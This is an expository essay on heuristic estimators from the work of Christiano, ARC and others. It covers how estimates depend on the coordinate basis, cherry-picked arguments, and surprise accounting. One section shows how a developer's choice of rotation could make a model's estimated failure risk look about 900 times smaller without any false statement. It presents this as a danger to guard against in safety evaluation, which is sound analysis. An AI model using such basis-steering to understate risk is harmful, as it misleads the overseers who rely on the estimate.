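|---|---|---|
| All 27 rows, columns and boxes | 9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 18 rows and columns, given valid boxes | 9!⁹ × (9!/504³)¹⁸ | 15,218 |
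| 12 rows and columns, given valid boxes | 9!⁹ × (9!/504³)¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| The rows as a group and the columns as a group, given valid boxes | B⁶/9!⁹ | 6.66 × 10²¹ |

Wu gives the first two. There are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways to fill the three cells that a row shares with a box.

The third estimate also uses the fact that one row constraint in each band of boxes is redundant, as is one column constraint in each stack. Three valid boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of their rows contain every digit once, the remaining row must as well. The same argument applies to columns.

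The last estimate, familiar from the literature on counting Sudoku grids, uses the exact number of ways to fill a band, B. There are 9! ways to fill the first box, 56 ways to divide the digits of the other two boxes among their rows, and 6⁶ ways to order them within those rows, so B = 9! × 56 × 6⁶, or about 9.48 × 10¹¹. Given valid boxes, all the rows are valid with probability B³/9!⁹. The columns have the same probability of being valid, and multiplying the two probabilities gives an estimate only 0.2 percent too low.

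Unlike the three circuit formulas, these estimates differ in how much information they take into account. Each one adds a proven fact to the one before, and together these facts improve the result by 26 orders of magnitude.

### When two estimates disagree about the sign

Sometimes neither calculation contains the other. A Hamiltonian cycle in a network of points and arrows visits every point once and returns to its start. Suppose each arrow has a weight, and the weight of a cycle is the product of its arrows' weights. With n points and an arrow from each to every other, there are (n − 1)! cycles. The task is to estimate their total weight.

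Christiano and colleagues begin with the estimate S₀ = (n − 1)! Wⁿ, where W is the average weight of all arrows. Every cycle leaves each point exactly once, which suggests replacing Wⁿ with the product, over all points, of the average weight of the arrows leaving that point. The resulting estimate is S_out. Every cycle also enters each point exactly once, so the same reasoning with incoming arrows gives S_in.

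For example, suppose that with three points, the two arrows into point 1 have weight −1 and the other four have weight 2. Both cycles have weight −1 × 2 × 2 = −4, so the true total is −8. The outgoing averages are 2, ½ and ½, so S_out is 2 × (2 × ½ × ½) = 1. The incoming averages are −1, 2 and 2, so S_in is 2 × (−1 × 2 × 2) = −8, which is exact. Reversing all the arrows swaps the two estimates, so S_out becomes exact and S_in has the wrong sign.

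Instead of choosing between them, Christiano and colleagues presume independence once more. If all weights are positive, imagine drawing n arrows at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Each estimate corrects S₀ for one event: that one arrow leaves every point, or that one arrow enters every point. Treating the two events as independent means applying both corrections, which gives

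S_in × S_out / S₀.

The extra factor of (n − 1)! in their printed formula must be a slip, because with equal weights all three estimates are exact and the combination should be too. If some weights are negative, they apply the rule separately to selections with a positive product and those with a negative product, then subtract the second result from the first. In the three-point example, the positive part is 5 × 0/5.63 = 0 and the negative part is 4 × 8/3.63 = 8.8. The combined estimate is therefore −8.8, which has the right sign but is 10 percent too large in magnitude.

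The combination can also do much worse than S₀, as Christiano and colleagues found when a few arrows were much heavier than the rest. In that case, a random draw often picks the same heavy arrow twice, which rules out both events, so the events are far from independent. Correcting for repeated arrows usually made the estimate better than either S_in or S_out.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach to a similar sum, the permanent of a matrix, which adds up all products of one entry from each row and column. It combines three predictors of the permanent by linear regression. This makes the remaining error uncorrelated with each predictor, but only on average over a distribution of matrices, which must also be chosen.

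### What the conditions on an estimator require

The 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues lists six conditions for a good heuristic estimator:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments accompany it.
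- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

None of these involves a basis, but the second and third, linearity and respect for proofs, constrain the estimates of equal expressions. If someone can prove X = Y, then they can also prove X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0. An estimator given both proofs as arguments must estimate X − Y as zero, so by linearity it must give X and Y the same estimate.

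Christiano and colleagues require an estimator to give two circuits equal estimates only once it has a proof that they compute the same function. Until then, it may return 30/64 for one and 1/4 for the other. They don't discuss rotations, so extending this to rotated networks is an inference. For a rotated network the proof takes one line, QᵀQ = I, so by their standards an estimate may depend on the basis only until the estimator receives that line as an argument.

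The conditions do not determine which value the two estimates should agree on. In the small network from the first section, diagonal propagation gave 0.564 in the original basis and 0.757 in the rotated one. Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because the variances from the two bases together determine the covariances. Since x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and the rotated coordinate u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has variance 1.8, x₁ and x₂ must have a covariance of 0.8 rather than the default of zero. The equal variances of x₁ and x₂ also imply that u₁ and u₂ have zero covariance, which confirms the default in the rotated basis. An estimator that uses the variances from both bases returns 0.757 for both versions.

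Pooling takes a lot of computation in a wide layer. In a layer with n coordinates, each basis supplies n variances, but these always sum to the trace of the covariance matrix, so every basis after the first adds at most n − 1 independent values. The full matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, and recovering it takes at least n/2 + 1 bases, or 129 when n is 256. An estimator that had to pool the variances from every rotation would end up doing covariance propagation.

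An estimator can agree across bases without respecting proofs. According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation meets every condition except respect for proofs. It can fail that condition even when it tracks all the cumulants of each order it includes, and so agrees in every linear basis. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth-order cumulant of 100, and the method sets the sixth-order cumulant to zero. It then estimates the average of (100X − X³)² as about −9,000, although a square is never negative. Replacing each such negative estimate with zero would discard the information used to compute it and break linearity.

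The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If another argument will predictably lower its estimate on average, the estimate should already be lower. Diagonal propagation can violate this principle. Suppose two Gaussian activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8. Zero is a fair guess for the covariance, and 2 for the variance of their sum. But the ReLU of the sum averages 0.757 in one case and 0.252 in the other, and the mean of these is 0.505, lower than the 0.564 that diagonal propagation gives. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees will therefore predictably lower the estimate on average. This application to bases is again an inference from the paper's principle.

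### The case for tolerating some dependence

There is a mathematical reason not to demand complete independence from the representation. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller study procedures that assign probabilities from partial information. They prove that if such a procedure ignores irrelevant information and never depends on how the situation is described, it can infer little beyond what follows logically from the facts. They also prove that this independence from the description is incompatible with even a weak default assumption of statistical independence.

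Logic alone does little to narrow an estimate. Suppose two jointly Gaussian activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, but their covariance is unknown. Their sum can have any variance from 0 to 4, so the average of its ReLU can be anywhere from 0 to 0.798. A procedure with no default assumptions can return only that range. Choosing 0.564, the value at zero covariance, requires preferring some description of the activations over others.

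Halpern and Koller's result covers much broader changes than rotations, so it doesn't rule out an estimate that is the same in every linear basis. As a compromise, they propose procedures that are invariant under a restricted class of changes, and they construct examples using relative entropy (KL divergence). Covariance propagation can be seen as such a compromise, though they don't make this comparison. Its default distribution, the Gaussian, stays Gaussian under linear changes of coordinates but not under nonlinear ones.

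The purpose of these estimates gives another reason to tolerate basis dependence. Sampling gives an answer that doesn't depend on the representation. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would give the same answer for a cryptographically obfuscated circuit, one rewritten to hide how it works without changing its outputs. They take this as a sign that sampling doesn't reveal why the circuit behaves as it does. They want estimators that derive a circuit's behavior from its definition, much as a proof does.

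An estimator that reasons from the definition has to start from a particular sequence of steps. It follows that the steps a network performs are evidence about which quantities to treat separately, although Christiano and colleagues do not apply the point to bases. A ReLU network applies a function to each neuron, so describing the layer in neuron coordinates follows the computation, and applying a random rotation first obscures it.

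This argument is good for neurons but weak for a transformer's residual stream, where no elementwise function acts. Even for neurons, the evidence is about how the network computes, and that does not make the neurons statistically independent.

### Choosing the basis to get the answer

On the opposing view, any dependence on the description is a fault in reasoning. *Measure Selection* (2013) describes representation independence as a possible principle of rationality and objects that maximum entropy violates it, because its results can depend on "non-essential choices of language and syntax". For example, if we know nothing about a proposition A, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If we describe the same proposition as "A₁ or A₂" and know nothing about either part, maximum entropy makes all four combinations of true and false equally likely, so the probability becomes 3/4.

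Basis dependence is a practical danger for a safety estimate because whoever chooses the basis can steer the result. In the earlier linear layer with two Gaussian activations of correlation 0.9, if a failure occurs when X₁ exceeds 4, its true probability is 32 in a million, and the original basis gives exactly that. Turning the axes by 22.5 degrees in one direction raises the variance that diagonal propagation assigns to X₁ from 1 to 1.45, and turning them as far in the other direction lowers it to 0.55.

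| Rotation | Variance assigned to X₁ | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | 1.45 | 447 |
| None | 1 | 32 |
| −22.5° | 0.55 | 0.035 |

A developer could thus make the risk look about 900 times smaller without changing a single output or stating anything false.

Christiano and colleagues analyze the corresponding problem for arguments, which they call cherry-picking. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 10,000 terms that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sum will usually be within a few hundred of zero. If someone proves the values of only the positive terms, each proof is valid, but the estimate rises to about 5,000. More arguments can therefore make an estimate worse, and no rule that updates only on the content of the arguments will prevent this.

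Letting an opponent present arguments for the other side does not always help. In one of their examples, each term is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the average is zero. If two debaters take turns revealing terms, the first reveals a 2 and the second a −1. Each round raises the estimate by 1 because the favorable terms are rarer but larger. For certain infinite sums with shrinking weights, the debate makes the estimate grow to infinity even though the true value is finite.

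They still consider the estimates reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. They write that judging selected arguments requires beliefs about how someone chose them, which their kind of estimator does not include. This suggests fixing the rule for choosing a basis before anyone sees the resulting estimate.

Fixing a rule for choosing the basis prevents deliberate steering, but not every rule is suitable. "Use the coordinates in which the weights are stored" would still give different risk estimates for a model before and after a developer rotates it to make quantization more accurate. The two versions behave identically before rounding, so they should have the same risk. The rule has to refer to something the rotation doesn't change. The invariant constructions of the previous section do this, but they require more computation or are less accurate.

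### Charging for the basis

A middle position would allow any basis but treat it as an argument with a price. No one in this literature proposes exactly this for rotations. The closest stated view is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces as a way to score explanations. The score has two parts, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

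The first part counts the explanation's free parameters, or how often it "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second part measures how unlikely the behavior still is given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input settings. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final gate joins them.

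| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the OR gate takes one bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) bits. Noticing the NOT pattern takes 15 more bits and removes barely more than that. Under the last pattern, the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE.

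The penalty is meant to exclude explanations that only replace one unexplained fact with others. Christiano and colleagues had already observed that one can prove such a circuit always outputs TRUE by checking every input. Each step of that proof holds by apparent coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it explains.

A freely chosen rotation has the same problem. In n dimensions, the first new axis takes n − 1 numbers to specify because it is a unit vector. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, so it takes n − 2, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. A covariance matrix has the same number of distinct covariances. For 256 coordinates, diagonal propagation in a chosen basis appears to use only 256 variances, but the choice of basis can carry another 32,640 numbers, which is enough to specify the entire covariance matrix. A designer who is free to choose any basis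 can therefore encode all the covariances in the rotation while still nominally presuming independence.

Once we count the information needed to specify a rotation, we can compare it on equal terms with a list of covariances. Rotating one pair of axes takes one angle, and tracking one covariance takes one number. Each also takes about 15 bits to identify the pair among the 32,640 possible pairs. Some useful rotations have short descriptions, such as "put one axis along (1, 1, …, 1)". The neuron basis needs no extra description if the estimator is already given the network's architecture. Learned features would need a long description, because each direction has its own fitted numbers.

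Whether a rotation saves more bits than it takes to specify depends on how many inputs are counted. Suppose specifying an angle takes 10 bits. For two Gaussian activations with correlation 0.9, rotating by the correct angle removes 1.2 bits of surprise per input, so the saving exceeds 10 bits after nine inputs. With a correlation of 1/16, it removes only 0.0028 bits per input, so about 3,500 inputs are needed. ARC's circuit has 256 possible inputs, so the total saving is well defined. For a network with continuous inputs, someone has to choose how many to count.

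Counting parameters also works poorly for bases defined by a rule. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix contain no free parameters, because the weights and the input distribution determine them. The count therefore includes only the statement of the rule, although computing the eigenvectors requires the whole covariance matrix. A fair comparison would have to include computation as well, and there is no agreed way to weigh running time against bits of description.

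The number of bits assigned to each choice depends on a prior assumption about what was likely. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit because ARC's example assumes that each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take four. For rotations, a uniform prior assigns the neuron basis as many bits as any other, while a prior centered on the neurons assigns it zero bits and assigns more to distant rotations. The second prior builds in the evidence from the network's own computation. Surprise accounting requires whoever uses it to state their prior openly, but it does not determine which prior is right.
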